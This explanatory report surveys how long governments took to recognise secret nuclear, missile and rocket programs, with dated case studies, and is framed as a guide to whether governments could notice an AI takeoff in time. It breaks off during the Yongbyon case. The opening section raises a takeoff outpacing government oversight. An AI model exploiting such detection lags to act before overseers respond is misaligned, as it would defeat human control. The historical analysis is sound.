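# How long governments took to notice technology surprises, and what that implies for an AI takeoff

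## What a detection lag is and how it is dated

A detection lag is the time between a step in a secret program and when an outside government recognizes what the program is. The best-documented examples come from nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and biological agents. Some of these programs ran for years before any foreign government understood them, but foreign analysts recognized others before the weapon existed. The lag matters because a government can respond only in the time left after it. The same would be true in an artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. If a takeoff ended before a government noticed it, any response would come too late to shape it.

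Comparing detection lags across cases requires measuring each one between the same kinds of events. For a single program, a lag counted from the first secret order can differ by a decade from one counted from the first explosion.

### Four dates and three lags

The program start (P) is the date of the decision, or of the first construction or funding, that set a program going. The capability date (C) is the date on which the thing first worked: a test, a first launch, the first enriched uranium, an agent in quantity. Recognition (R) is the date on which a government's own analysts first stated in an assessment, with some stated degree of confidence, what the activity was. The response (A, for act) is the first policy act that changed something, such as an order, a budget, a sanction or a strike. Three subtractions follow:

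- start-to-recognition lag = R − P
- capability-to-recognition lag = R − C
- response lag = A − R

The start-to-recognition lag is normally positive, since nobody can recognize a program before it exists. The capability-to-recognition lag, R − C, can be positive or negative. Suppose a state decides to build a bomb in 2000 and tests one in 2006. If a rival's analysts recognize the program in 2003, R − C is −3 years, and the rival has three years of warning before the test. If they recognize it in 2007, R − C is +1 year, and the state has had a working bomb for a year without its rival knowing.

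Subtracting one lag from the other gives (R − P) − (R − C) = C − P, the time the program took to succeed. Warning therefore depends on both the builder's speed and the observer's skill. Analysts who always need three years to recognize a program will have three years of warning if it takes six years to succeed, and none if it takes two.

In the cases that follow, the lag ends at recognition, which is easy to confuse with three other events. Collection comes before recognition, when a photograph or an informant's report sits in a file and perhaps nobody has yet understood it. Public disclosure is when newspapers or governments tell everyone else. Confirmation is when inspectors, captured documents or the program's owners remove the remaining doubt. The lag is measured to recognition because an unread photograph cannot inform a decision, and the timing of disclosure and confirmation often depends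 on the choices of the people who kept the secret.

### Why the nuclear material is the slow step

Most of the best-dated cases are nuclear. Their timing depends on the fact that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), and making either takes much longer and is much more visible than turning it into a weapon.

Plutonium is made in reactors, where some of the uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Workers then extract it from the spent fuel in a chemical plant. Uranium for a bomb starts from ore, but only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a weapon relies on. An enrichment plant has to raise that share, typically to around 90 percent. Many plants do this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges, which push the heavier uranium-238 outward. Each centrifuge separates very little, so operators connect large numbers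 of them in a cascade.

The effort is large because it takes tonnes of natural uranium to make kilograms of HEU. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) gives the example of a plant that makes 90 percent HEU and leaves 0.35 percent uranium-235 in its waste. Natural uranium is 0.71 percent uranium-235, and as much uranium-235 must leave the plant as enters it, so the ratio of product to feed is (0.71 − 0.35) / (90 − 0.35), or about 0.004. A tonne of natural uranium therefore gives about four kilograms of HEU. South Africa's first complete device used 55 kilograms at 80 percent enrichment, which would take about 12 tonnes of feed at the same waste level.

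All this leaves a footprint, meaning whatever an outsider can observe of a program: buildings, heat, fallout, purchases, signals or people. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said in MIT News' *Explained* that plutonium is easier to detect than enriched uranium. Reactors give off heat that infrared satellites can look for, and they leak radioactive xenon and krypton, although a careful state could suppress both signs. Enrichment plants give off fewer signs, but an occasional gas leak forms a distinctive dust, for which Kemp hoped to develop cheap detectors. Once a state has enough material, he said, assembly could take place in an office building or "even in a big kitchen".

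Finished weapons are no easier to find. The National Research Council estimated that radiation from stored weapons or material is detectable only from roughly 100 meters away or less, and noted that a house-sized building could hold hundreds of weapons. It considered a leak by someone who knows about a store the surest way to find it. An outsider who misses the production stage must therefore rely on an informant or wait for a test.

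### A worked example: South Africa

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. The record is unusually complete because the government later opened the program to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs. The case also shows how much a detection lag can change depending on the date chosen.

Prime Minister John Vorster announced South Africa's enrichment project to Parliament on 20 July 1970 and stressed its peaceful purpose. The government kept its work on a nuclear explosive secret, and sources disagree about when that work became a weapons program. *The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993) records that a minister approved secret research on nuclear explosives in March 1971, nominally for mining, and that Vorster approved a limited weapons program as a deterrent in 1974. President F. W. de Klerk also gave 1974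 in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993). Stumpf (1995), who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, agreed that the head of government approved an explosive and a test site in 1974 but maintained that the purpose stayed peaceful until about 1977. The chronology *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) gives two other dates, 1973 from a US intelligence report and October 1978 from officials of Armscor, the state arms company that later took over the work. Kelley, the only member of the IAEA team with clearance to examine the weapon designs, writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that a nuclear explosive was already a subsidiary goal when the state enrichment company opened in 1970.

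Work on test shafts at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert, began in 1975, and the first was complete by November 1976. By mid-1977 the scientists had a full-scale device but no highly enriched uranium to put in it. They planned a "cold" test with a depleted uranium core for August and a nuclear explosion for 1978.

According to Barletta and Ellington, the Soviet Union noticed the South African site first. A Soviet satellite found it on 30 July 1977, another passed over it four more times on 6 August, and Moscow then alerted Washington. The Wilson Center's *Proliferation Watch* (2013), a collection of declassified US assessments, covers the American side. In a draft reply of 10 August, US officials asked the Soviets for the site's coordinates, size and layout. US satellites were photographing it on 12 August. By the end of the month, the two superpowers had pressed South Africa to stop, and it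 had abandoned the site.

The next month analysts at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, called Vastrap a "probable" site for underground nuclear tests, while also considering other explanations. They saw no evidence that South Africa had produced material for a bomb, and it had not, since the first HEU left the pilot plant in January 1978. In about July 1978 analysts writing an assessment for the whole US intelligence community went further. They found "persuasive but circumstantial evidence" of an effort to develop nuclear weapons and were convinced that Vastrap was a test site. But they still considered South Africa's ability to make HEU unclear, about six months after it had made some.

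South Africa's first bomb is almost as hard to date as the first decision. In November 1979 the scientists completed a device with an HEU core, suitable for an underground demonstration but not for an aircraft. Armscor finished a deliverable prototype in December 1982 according to the IAEA, or in April 1982 according to another account that Barletta and Ellington cite. The first production model to pass Armscor's own qualification followed in August 1987. The IAEA attributed the long gap mainly to a rigorous program of safety and security engineering. Kelley writes that a dummy test exposed a serious safety defect, and that South Africa had no usable weapon from 1982 to 1988.

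In November 1989 de Klerk's government decided to end South Africa's nuclear weapons program, and on 26 February 1990 he ordered the weapons dismantled. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, promising not to make nuclear weapons, and the last highly enriched uranium went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation that September. De Klerk disclosed the program to Parliament on 24 March 1993. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that its findings were consistent with his account.

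The table applies three possible end points to this one history. The lags are simple subtraction from the dates above, to the nearest month.

| Date chosen as the beginning | To August 1977 (US and Soviet pressure over the site) | To July 1978 (US inter-agency assessment) | To March 1993 (public admission) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1971: research on explosives approved | +6 years 5 months | +7 years 4 months | +22 years |
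| 1974: device and test site approved | +2 years 8 months to +3 years 7 months | +3 years 7 months to +4 years 6 months | +18 years 3 months to +19 years 2 months |
| October 1978: turn to weapons, on Armscor's account | −1 year 2 months | −3 months | +14 years 5 months |
| January 1978: first HEU | −5 months | +6 months | +15 years 2 months |
| November 1979: first complete device | −2 years 3 months | −1 year 4 months | +13 years 4 months |
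| December 1982: first deliverable prototype | −5 years 4 months | −4 years 5 months | +10 years 3 months |
| August 1987: first qualified production model | −10 years | −9 years 1 month | +5 years 7 months |

This case can be called an intelligence failure by citing the last column, where the bomb goes undetected for 13 years, or a success by citing two to ten years of warning. The October 1978 row is nearly absurd, because it implies that foreign governments recognized a weapons program before it began. In the row for the first HEU, the lag is positive or negative depending on which American judgment one accepts.

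The March 1993 column mostly reflects South African policy. The strategy Vorster approved in 1978 was to neither confirm nor deny a nuclear capability, and Stumpf writes that officials considered announcing it when the country joined the treaty in 1991 but decided against it. De Klerk said the earlier denials were meant to keep people uncertain, according to the Los Angeles Times article *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. When he spoke, the last of the HEU had been out of the weapons for a year and a half. The next day, CIA analysts judged in *South Africa* (1993) that press reports and outside scrutiny had probably forced the disclosure. The date of a confession like this is therefore weak evidence of when foreign governments worked out the truth.

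Sources disagree about how much US officials had worked out about South Africa's nuclear program. Pabian (1995), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, argues that the exposure of the test site removed most, if not all, doubt about the country's intentions and capabilities, so its later admission was no major shock to US intelligence. *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016), a RAND doctoral dissertation, instead treats South Africa as a case of successful long-term deception, in which the outside world never became aware that the weapons existed. Pabian had followed the program for the US Department of Energy for over 20 years, which makes him well informed and perhaps also inclined to defend the record. But the two accounts address different questions. US officials recognized early that South Africa was seeking a bomb, but they did not know how far it had got. A recognition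 date marks only when they recognized the effort, so a long warning time does not imply good knowledge of a rival's progress.

### Coding rules

The rules below fix the choices that the South African case leaves open, and they apply to every case that follows.

Each recognition date applies to one government. Unless otherwise noted, that government is the United States, which has released many of its old assessments. Earlier recognition by another government is dated separately. For South Africa, the Soviet date is no later than 6 August 1977. A tip from another government counts as collection until the receiving government's analysts adopt the judgment, so the Soviet message did not by itself end the American lag.

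The range of possible recognition dates starts with the first assessment by a single agency and ends with an assessment agreed across agencies. One analyst's private hunch doesn't count. If a government acts openly on a judgment before the earliest surviving paper that contains it, officials must have reached that judgment by the date of the act, so the range starts there. The United States was pressing South Africa over a nuclear test in August 1977, a month before the Livermore study, so the American range runs from August 1977 to July 1978. The Nuclear Museum quotes a US official who was "99 percent certain" about the test preparations, which fits the early date. Where a case needs a single date, this report uses the start of the range, because a government that is confident enough to act has recognized something.

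The program start is the first decision that committed money or construction to a working device. The stated purpose doesn't matter, because a mining explosive and a crude bomb are much the same object, and officials have good reason to describe a weapon as something else. South Africa's program therefore starts in 1974. The 1971 approval covered preliminary research, and the disagreement over 1974 is about motive, which doesn't affect the date.

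The capability date is when a program first achieved what outsiders were trying to detect. For an enrichment plant, this is when it first produced enriched uranium. For a bomb program, it is the first test or, if there was no test, the first complete device. South Africa's date is therefore November 1979, when it completed its first device. Later dates, such as that of the first deliverable weapon, reflect military usefulness, which matters for policy but varies too much between programs to compare.

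When sources disagree or give only a year, each date becomes an interval, and so does the lag. If the program started between P₁ and P₂ and recognition fell between R₁ and R₂, the shortest possible lag is R₁ − P₂ and the longest is R₂ − P₁. South Africa's start-to-recognition lag is between 2 years 8 months and 4 years 6 months. Its capability-to-recognition lag is between −2 years 3 months and −1 year 4 months. Both ends are negative, so the United States had warning on either reading. Some programs ended, or their records stop, before anyone recognized them. These are censored cases, whose lags have a known minimum but no known maximum. Programs that nobody has ever found are missing from the data.

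Declassification can change any of these dates. Recognition is dated to the first confident assessment, so an older document can only move that date earlier and shorten the lag. Any start-to-recognition lag based on released papers is therefore an upper limit as far as the recognition date is concerned. New evidence about when a program began usually lengthens the lag. For example, a 1983 US report, partly released only in 1997, placed the formal launch of South Africa's program in 1973. If it is right, the start is up to a year or so earlier and the lag is that much longer.

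Releases are also erratic. The US government first published the satellite photographs of Vastrap in 2013. Its 1979 study of a mysterious flash over the South Atlantic, possibly a nuclear test, has two public versions, from 2004 and 2013. The Wilson Center editors found passages blacked out in the 2013 version that were legible in the 2004 one. Some evidence will never come out. South African officials had destroyed most of the program's classified documents by the day before de Klerk's speech. Kelley reports that the IAEA lost nearly all the detailed records of its 1993 visits; a file clerk destroyed some of the last of them in 2009. The dates of the South African decisions now rest largely on what participants told investigators afterwards, and the range for 1974 may never narrow.

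## Nuclear tests and rocket launches

South Africa never exploded a nuclear device, so foreign analysts had to judge its program from a drilling site and from guesses about its uranium. Most other nuclear states have tested, and nuclear tests and rocket launches both give off signals that travel far beyond a country's borders. In these cases, the lag between capability and recognition is usually hours or weeks.

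In this section, recognition means noticing the test or launch itself, since outside governments often knew about the program long before. In October 1946, nearly three years before the first Soviet atomic test, CIA analysts were already estimating when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Measured from that test, their lag in recognizing the program was negative.

### The signals

A nuclear explosion in the open air vaporizes the bomb. The vapor condenses into radioactive particles, or fallout, which the wind can carry for thousands of kilometers. Fallout takes days to reach a distant detector, but chemists can use it to show that the explosion was nuclear and work out what the bomb contained.

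An underground explosion traps most of its fallout but shakes the ground. Seismic waves cross the planet in about twenty minutes, so a network of seismometers can locate a large blast within an hour. It is hard to tell a small nuclear explosion from a large chemical one by their seismic waves. Explosions also send low-frequency sound through the air at roughly 1,000 kilometers an hour. After a 30-megaton Soviet test in the Arctic, TIME reported that the United States had instruments for measuring vibrations in the earth, the air and the ocean.

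Rockets are easier to observe. Infrared satellites can detect the hot exhaust, and radar can track the vehicle. If a satellite transmits by radio, anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal.

### The Soviet test of 29 August 1949

In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, who had just joined the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the military had any means of detecting a Soviet nuclear test. It had none, according to *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, who all worked on detection for the US Naval Research Laboratory. That September the army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, gave the air force the job of detecting tests.

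Many experts thought it impossible to detect a distant atomic test. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, expected a high-altitude explosion to leave particles too few and too small to collect. Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of a small instrument company called Tracerlab, calculated that the hot debris would clump into larger particles. During US tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948, filters collected usable debris thousands of miles away, which supported his calculation. Seismic and acoustic instruments did badly in the same tests, so the air force relied mainly on filters carried by aircraft.

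By April 1949, converted B-29 bombers were flying regular missions from Alaska to the North Pole and to Japan. The crews changed a paper filter every three hours without knowing what it was for. After each flight, technicians measured the filters' radioactivity, and a reading above a set level triggered an alert. All 111 alerts before September 1949 had natural causes.

Alert 112 came on 3 September, five days after the Soviet test in Kazakhstan. A plane flying from Japan to Alaska had exposed a paper filter for three hours at 18,000 feet, and the filter gave 85 counts a minute. Northrup and Rock, two insiders, wrote in the CIA's classified journal in 1966 that the air force had lowered the alert level from 100 counts to 50 shortly before the flight. That filter would not have triggered an alert under the old level, but a second one from the same plane, which read 153, would have.

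Staff in Washington spent the holiday weekend plotting how fast the radioactivity faded, and the readings looked more and more like those of fresh fission products, the atoms left over when uranium or plutonium splits. The air force sent out more planes, and between 3 and 16 September, 92 special flights collected over 500 radioactive samples between Guam and the North Pole, and from California to the British Isles.

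Tracerlab's chemists in California then had to show that all this material came from one event. They dissolved the filters, separated the isotopes and worked out when each had formed. The method relies on the fact that different isotopes decay at different speeds. If fission makes two isotopes in a known ratio R₀, and a later sample contains them in the ratio R, the time since fission is

t = ln(R₀/R) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

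where λ is each isotope's decay rate, equal to 0.693 divided by its half-life. For example, barium-140 has a half-life of about 13 days and cerium-144 one of about 285 days. If the ratio of barium to cerium has fallen to half its starting value, the fission happened about 13 days earlier. In a bomb all the isotopes form at the same moment, so every pair gives the same date. A reactor makes them over weeks or months, and the dates disagree.

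Tracerlab put the explosion at midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, within an hour of the actual time, according to Invention & Technology. The air force officially gave a wider range, 27 to 30 August, according to Burr (2009), who edits declassified nuclear documents for the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington.

The government remained officially unsure while the chemists worked. On 9 September the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave President Harry Truman a short paper on the abnormal radioactivity. The paper, *Report of Surveilance* (1949), listed four possible causes: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the US plutonium plant at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet plant. A volcano in northern Japan had been active on 2 September. Hillenkoetter reported no confirmation of an explosion, so the paper doesn't count as recognition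 under the coding rules.

Other evidence soon accumulated. The British, alerted by Washington, flew their own sampling missions as the air mass passed north of Scotland. Without the alert, Burr notes, their next routine flight would have been on 14 September and might have missed important evidence. The Navy had been collecting rainwater from clean aluminum roofs in Washington and at Kodiak, Alaska, because rain washes fallout out of the air. Its chemists added aluminum sulfate to make the radioactive particles settle, and found fission products in the sediment. Friedman and colleagues date the first positive reading on the Navy's air monitor in Washington to 10 September. By 14 September, one senior scientist later recalled, 95 percent of the experts studying the data were convinced that it was a bomb.

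Meanwhile, the detection program was about to lose its funding. A review panel appointed that spring had recommended a budget $1.7 million below what the program had already committed, and by 16 September the military's research board had ordered a halt to spending. According to Northrup and Rock, the board's chairman had to be persuaded to reverse the order.

On 19 September, the air force's detection office concluded in a technical memorandum that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb. The next day, an expert panel reported the same conclusion after reviewing evidence from Tracerlab, Los Alamos, the Navy and the British. Vannevar Bush, who had run US wartime research, chaired the panel, and Oppenheimer was a member. The air force's chief of staff sent both papers to the secretary of defense with a covering memorandum, which the catalog entry for the U.S. Air Force's *Long Range Detection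 of Atomic Explosions* (1949) dates to about 21 September. According to Lynch's *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* (2019), intelligence officials confirmed the test to Truman that day.

Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. Notes by his aide George Elsey, kept with the draft of the White House's *Statement by the President* (1949), record that officials had told Truman about ten days earlier that scientists were sure. The military wanted to announce the test at once. Truman waited because he wanted certainty, and because Britain was about to devalue the pound and he thought two shocks would be too much. Northrup and Rock add that officials at a meeting on 23 September were discussing a further delay when they heard that a rumor of the test was about to reach the press.

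The first sample came 5 days after the test, recognition came after 21 or 22 days, and the public announcement came after 25. Elsey's notes suggest that some scientists were confident by about day 15, but a briefing recalled from memory is weaker evidence than a dated memorandum.

### Detection lag and forecast error

US officials detected the first Soviet nuclear test within weeks in 1949, but their forecast error, the gap between the date analysts predicted and the date of the test, was several years.

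According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the CIA's estimates office expected in October 1946 that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 its analysts called mid-1953 "the most probable date" and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. The test came about three years and ten months before their most probable date and about ten months before their earliest.

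The mistake came mainly from underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. Analysts relied on prewar geological surveys and believed that the Soviet Union had little usable ore. Uranium producers use pure calcium to extract the metal from ore, and a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union each month. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The shipments implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts trusted the geology and concluded that the ore could not exist. The Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals. Steury also blames the analysts' use of the American project as a timetable, since Soviet scientists had stolen US designs and already knew that a bomb would work.

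A June 1947 calculation came closer. Analysts assumed, as a worst case, that Soviet progress would match the American pace from then on, and estimated January 1950 as the earliest date for a single Soviet bomb, four months after the first Soviet test.

The government rarely combined the two kinds of knowledge. On 20 September, the day Bush's panel reported, the CIA's estimates office issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Burr attributes this to the office's isolation from scientific intelligence. In October, Hillenkoetter told Congress that the estimate had been off by only "a few months", but he was measuring from mid-1950, while the senators who objected were measuring from mid-1953.

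### Sputnik

The United States learned of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, within hours of its launch. The Soviet Union put the satellite into orbit on 4 October 1957 and announced the launch, and radio receivers in the United States picked up its beeping that evening.

Sputnik's launch stunned the American public, but US analysts had come close to predicting it. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* cites a December 1955 estimate that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and a March 1957 estimate that they could do it before the end of 1957. In January 1956 the CIA's scientific office had given too early a date, judging a launch possible in late 1956 or early 1957 if Moscow spared no expense. The CIA says the same office reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. The agency has an interest in rebutting the charge that it failed, and the paper appeared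 in its own journal, but the case rests on estimates dated before the launch.

Strategic warning is knowing that an event is coming, and tactical warning is knowing when. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower had strategic warning but only rough tactical warning, and he chose not to race the Soviets to launch a satellite. The forecasts were better than those before the 1949 Soviet atomic test, partly because Soviet scientists had said publicly that they meant to launch a satellite, whereas Stalin's officials had kept the bomb secret.

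### China, India and North Korea

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964 and announced it the same day. President Lyndon Johnson said within hours that the US detection system had confirmed it. US officials had expected a test. In late August, US analysts had judged that a site in western China was almost certainly for nuclear testing, though they doubted that China would have enough material for a test before the end of the year. On 29 September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said publicly that an explosion might come in the near future.

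US analysts had expected China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, to use plutonium, but within days the fallout showed uranium-235. China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou had made its first weapons-grade uranium that January, while US analysts still thought the plant was unfinished. The US noticed the test within a few hours, but it took about nine months to learn that China was making weapons-grade uranium, and it learned this only because China chose to test.

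India tested a nuclear device underground on 18 May 1974, announced the test that day and called the device peaceful. A 1972 US estimate had put the chance of an Indian test within several years at about even, but no agency warned that one was near. In late 1995 US satellites photographed preparations at the same desert site, and US diplomats pressed India to stop. India then hid its preparations better. When it tested again on 11 May 1998, the US government learned of it from the Indian prime minister's announcement, although his party had openly promised to make India a nuclear power. In a review, the retired admiral David Jeremiah blamed, among other things, analysts' assumption that the new government would reason as Americans would.

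US satellites had watched North Korea's plutonium reactor for years before the country announced on 3 October 2006 that it would test a weapon. It did so on 9 October, and seismometers around the world recorded the shock within minutes. The yield was under a kiloton, small enough that a large pile of ordinary explosives could have produced the signal. US aircraft collected air samples on 11 October, and on 16 October the US government announced that the debris confirmed a nuclear explosion. The lag is therefore a few minutes if the seismic signal and North Korea's own statement are enough evidence, and up to seven days if debris is also required.

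### The hypersonic test of 2021

On 16 October 2021 the Financial Times reported that China had sent a nuclear-capable hypersonic glide vehicle around the world that summer. Such a vehicle flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver on its way down, which makes it harder to intercept than an ordinary warhead. The newspaper's sources said that the vehicle had missed its target by about two dozen miles and that the test had surprised US intelligence. China's foreign ministry described the flight as a test of a reusable spacecraft. Later reports described two flights, on 27 July and 13 August.

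The 81 days between the first flight and the press report measure how long the test took to become public, though they are often treated as the time the United States took to notice. American satellites watch for launches continuously, so officials probably knew of the launch within minutes, but no government has published the date on which analysts worked out what the rocket carried. On 20 September the US air force secretary, Frank Kendall, spoke publicly of the possibility of Chinese strikes from space, which suggests that analysts had worked it out within about eight weeks of the flight.

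The table lists the US lags, by subtraction from the dates above.

| Event | Capability date | Recognition date | Capability-to-recognition lag | Forecast beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet nuclear test | 29 August 1949 | 19–20 September 1949 | 21–22 days | Most probable date mid-1953 |
| Sputnik | 4 October 1957 | Same day | Hours | Yes, before the end of 1957 |
| First Chinese nuclear test | 16 October 1964 | Same day | Hours | Yes, but expected to use plutonium |
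| First Indian nuclear test | 18 May 1974 | Same day | Hours | Thought possible, no warning of date |
| Indian tests of 1998 | 11 May 1998 | Same day | Hours | No |
| First North Korean nuclear test | 9 October 2006 | 9–16 October 2006 | Minutes to 7 days | Yes, North Korea announced it |
| Chinese hypersonic test | 27 July 2021 | Not published; probably by 20 September 2021 | At most about 8 weeks | Reportedly not |

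Five of the seven lags are short partly because the country that ran the test announced it. Only the 1949 Soviet test and the hypersonic test fairly show how well detection works when a government doesn't announce its test.

### Detection after the fact

A test or launch shows that a program has already succeeded, however quickly sensors detect it. On 19 September 1949, US officials learned that the Soviet Union had had a working bomb for three weeks. Better air filters could have shortened that delay by days, but warning before the test would have required a better forecast.

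Some tests go undetected. India announced two more explosions on 13 May 1998, both below a kiloton, and seismologists abroad found no trace of them. A state may also build nuclear weapons without testing them, as South Africa did. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the design.

Even clear detection of a test does not show how many weapons a rival has. In October 1949 the US air force estimated that the Soviets could already bomb targets in the northwestern United States and fly home. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951, and began producing them in quantity in 1953.

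## Reactors, missile bases and other large sites

A nuclear test reveals a program when it succeeds, but a reactor or missile base becomes visible much earlier because its builders have to clear land, dig foundations and pour concrete in the open. Foreign governments therefore have a chance to recognize the site before it works. They did so in five of the six cases below, although most took three to seven years.

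### From broken ground to a confident judgment

Finding a large site usually takes four steps. Builders break ground, which makes the site visible. Someone then collects a trace of it, such as an aerial photograph or a diplomat's report of a conversation. An analyst recognizes the pattern, usually because it resembles something already known. Finally, a second source confirms this reading. The start-to-recognition lag is the sum of the delays in these steps.

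Analysts recognize a site quickly when they know what to look for. Soviet crews in the early 1960s arranged their SA-2 antiaircraft missiles in a standard layout, and the National Security Archive's *Photo Gallery* compares a finished site to a Star of David. When a spy plane photographed one in Cuba in August 1962, an interpreter reportedly recognized it within minutes of seeing the film.

Analysts can't use a reactor's heat to identify it until it is running. Before then, they have to rely on its shape, its water supply, and the people and goods that arrive at the site.

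### Dimona

Israel's reactor near Dimona, in the Negev Desert, is a well-documented case of a site that foreign officials heard about early but took a long time to understand. In 1955 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion started a secret study of whether Israel could build a nuclear program, and put a young defense official, Shimon Peres, in charge. The coding rules don't count a feasibility study as the start of a program, so the start date is October 1957, when Peres signed an agreement with France for a large reactor similar to one at Marcoule that made plutonium for French weapons. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr 2015) gives both 3 and 30 October as the date of the agreement. Excavation started in early 1958, according to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*.

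Israel had good cover because any talk of an Israeli reactor could refer to the small research reactor that the United States was supplying at Soreq, where construction began in January 1958.

In March 1958 the US State Department asked its embassy in Tel Aviv to report on all Israeli nuclear work, citing a newspaper story that France was supplying Israel with uranium. On 15 April an embassy officer questioned Ernst David Bergmann, who chaired Israel's Atomic Energy Commission. Bergmann dismissed the story but mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor within about two and a half years. American analysts assumed he meant Soreq. The State Department then filed the embassy's dispatch under research and development, where someone looking for nuclear intelligence was unlikely to find it.

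A second clue came from Norway, which agreed in February 1959 to sell Israel 20 tons of heavy water, a substance that lets a reactor run on natural uranium. The Norwegian foreign ministry told an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission about the sale in June, without giving the quantity. An American diplomat in Oslo sent a record of the conversation to Washington, where it stayed with mid-level officials at the State Department and the commission. Senior officials there did not see it until December 1960, although the CIA had learned of the sale by another route some months earlier. Britain also knew, because the heavy water came from its own surplus, but it did not tell Washington.

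The third clue was an intelligence report on the Negev site in mid-1959. Analysts discounted it because other information in it was demonstrably untrue. That is a reasonable way to treat a doubtful source, but the part about the Negev was right.

The fourth clue was the first to prompt an investigation. In late July 1960 an employee of the American company that had installed the Soreq reactor told US diplomats that, according to an Israeli oil executive, French workers had been building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba for about two years. The embassy reported this on 2 August. The news took several weeks to reach nuclear specialists in Washington, and the State Department did not send out the CIA's follow-up questions, which were marked as routine, until 19 October.

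Israeli and French officials gave misleading answers. In September an Israeli Treasury official, flying over the area with the US ambassador, said the site was a textile plant. He told Cohen and Burr in 2015 that he had made the story up on the spot. In Paris, a member of the French atomic energy commission denied that France was helping Israel to build a power reactor. This was literally true, since Dimona was designed to make plutonium, not electricity. By then American and British military attachés were photographing the site from the ground, and the reactor dome was clearly visible.

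Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, was the second source. He visited Israel in November 1960 as a consultant and noticed that his hosts were training far more nuclear specialists than their declared program needed. One researcher let slip that a laboratory expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium. Gomberg briefed officials in Washington on 1 December. They showed him photographs of the site, and he thought it looked very much like Marcoule.

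The next day the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, an interagency group of nuclear analysts, reported that Israel was building a large reactor and a plutonium separation plant. On 8 December US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of the complex. American recognition therefore came between 2 and 8 December 1960, about three years and two months after the agreement with France.

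Collecting information took very little of that time. Bergmann made his remark to the embassy about six months after the signing, and recognition came two years and eight months after that. The agencies concluded in their own January 1961 review that they could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year earlier from information they already had. Once specialists took the oil executive's story seriously, recognition took about four months.

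The United States still had years of warning. Most histories date the reactor's first operation to late 1963, three years after the United States recognized it. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* dates the first Israeli nuclear devices to the eve of the June 1967 war, six and a half years after that recognition.

One account suggests a much shorter lag. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic center, later said that U-2 spy planes photographed the excavation in early or mid-1958 and that analysts judged it a "probable" nuclear site. He said the center's director showed the pictures to President Eisenhower and to Lewis Strauss, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, and neither man reacted. If a dated assessment ever supports this, recognition came within about nine months of the French agreement, and the rest of the delay came from a decision not to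 act. The 1961 review does not mention U-2 photographs, though Cohen and Burr suggest that a more secret version of it may exist. They also report a former CIA station chief's suspicion that officials sympathetic to Israel had held information back. Both claims rest on recollection, so December 1960 remains the recognition date, though the true date may be earlier.

American officials then lost part of what they had learned. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes the committee's report of 2 December as the only known US intelligence report of the period to say unequivocally that Dimona would include a separation plant. Later estimates treated the plant as something Israel had not yet decided to build. Israel finished it underground by 1965, and in 1967 visiting US inspectors wrote that no such plant existed or was under construction.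 Nobody has explained why the 1960 judgment disappeared, though even a confident assessment can fade if it reaches only a few people.

The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* shows that other governments did no better. In September 1961, nine months after the American estimate, British analysts wrote that Israel's nuclear program was probably partly military. As late as 1985, the West German intelligence service told a minister that it had found no proof of Israeli nuclear weapons.

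### Yongbyon

American analysts identified North Korea's plutonium reactor before they understood its purpose. Construction at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, began in about 1979 or 1980. In 1983 the CIA wrote in a paper that it saw "no basis for believing" that North Korea had the facilities or materials for a nuclear weapon (Froscher 2019, *North Korea's Nuclear Program*). By April 1984 the agency had determined that the reactor, once finished, could make significant quantities of weapons-grade plutonium. The reactor started up in August 1985, at least 16 months later, and was in regular operation by early 1986.

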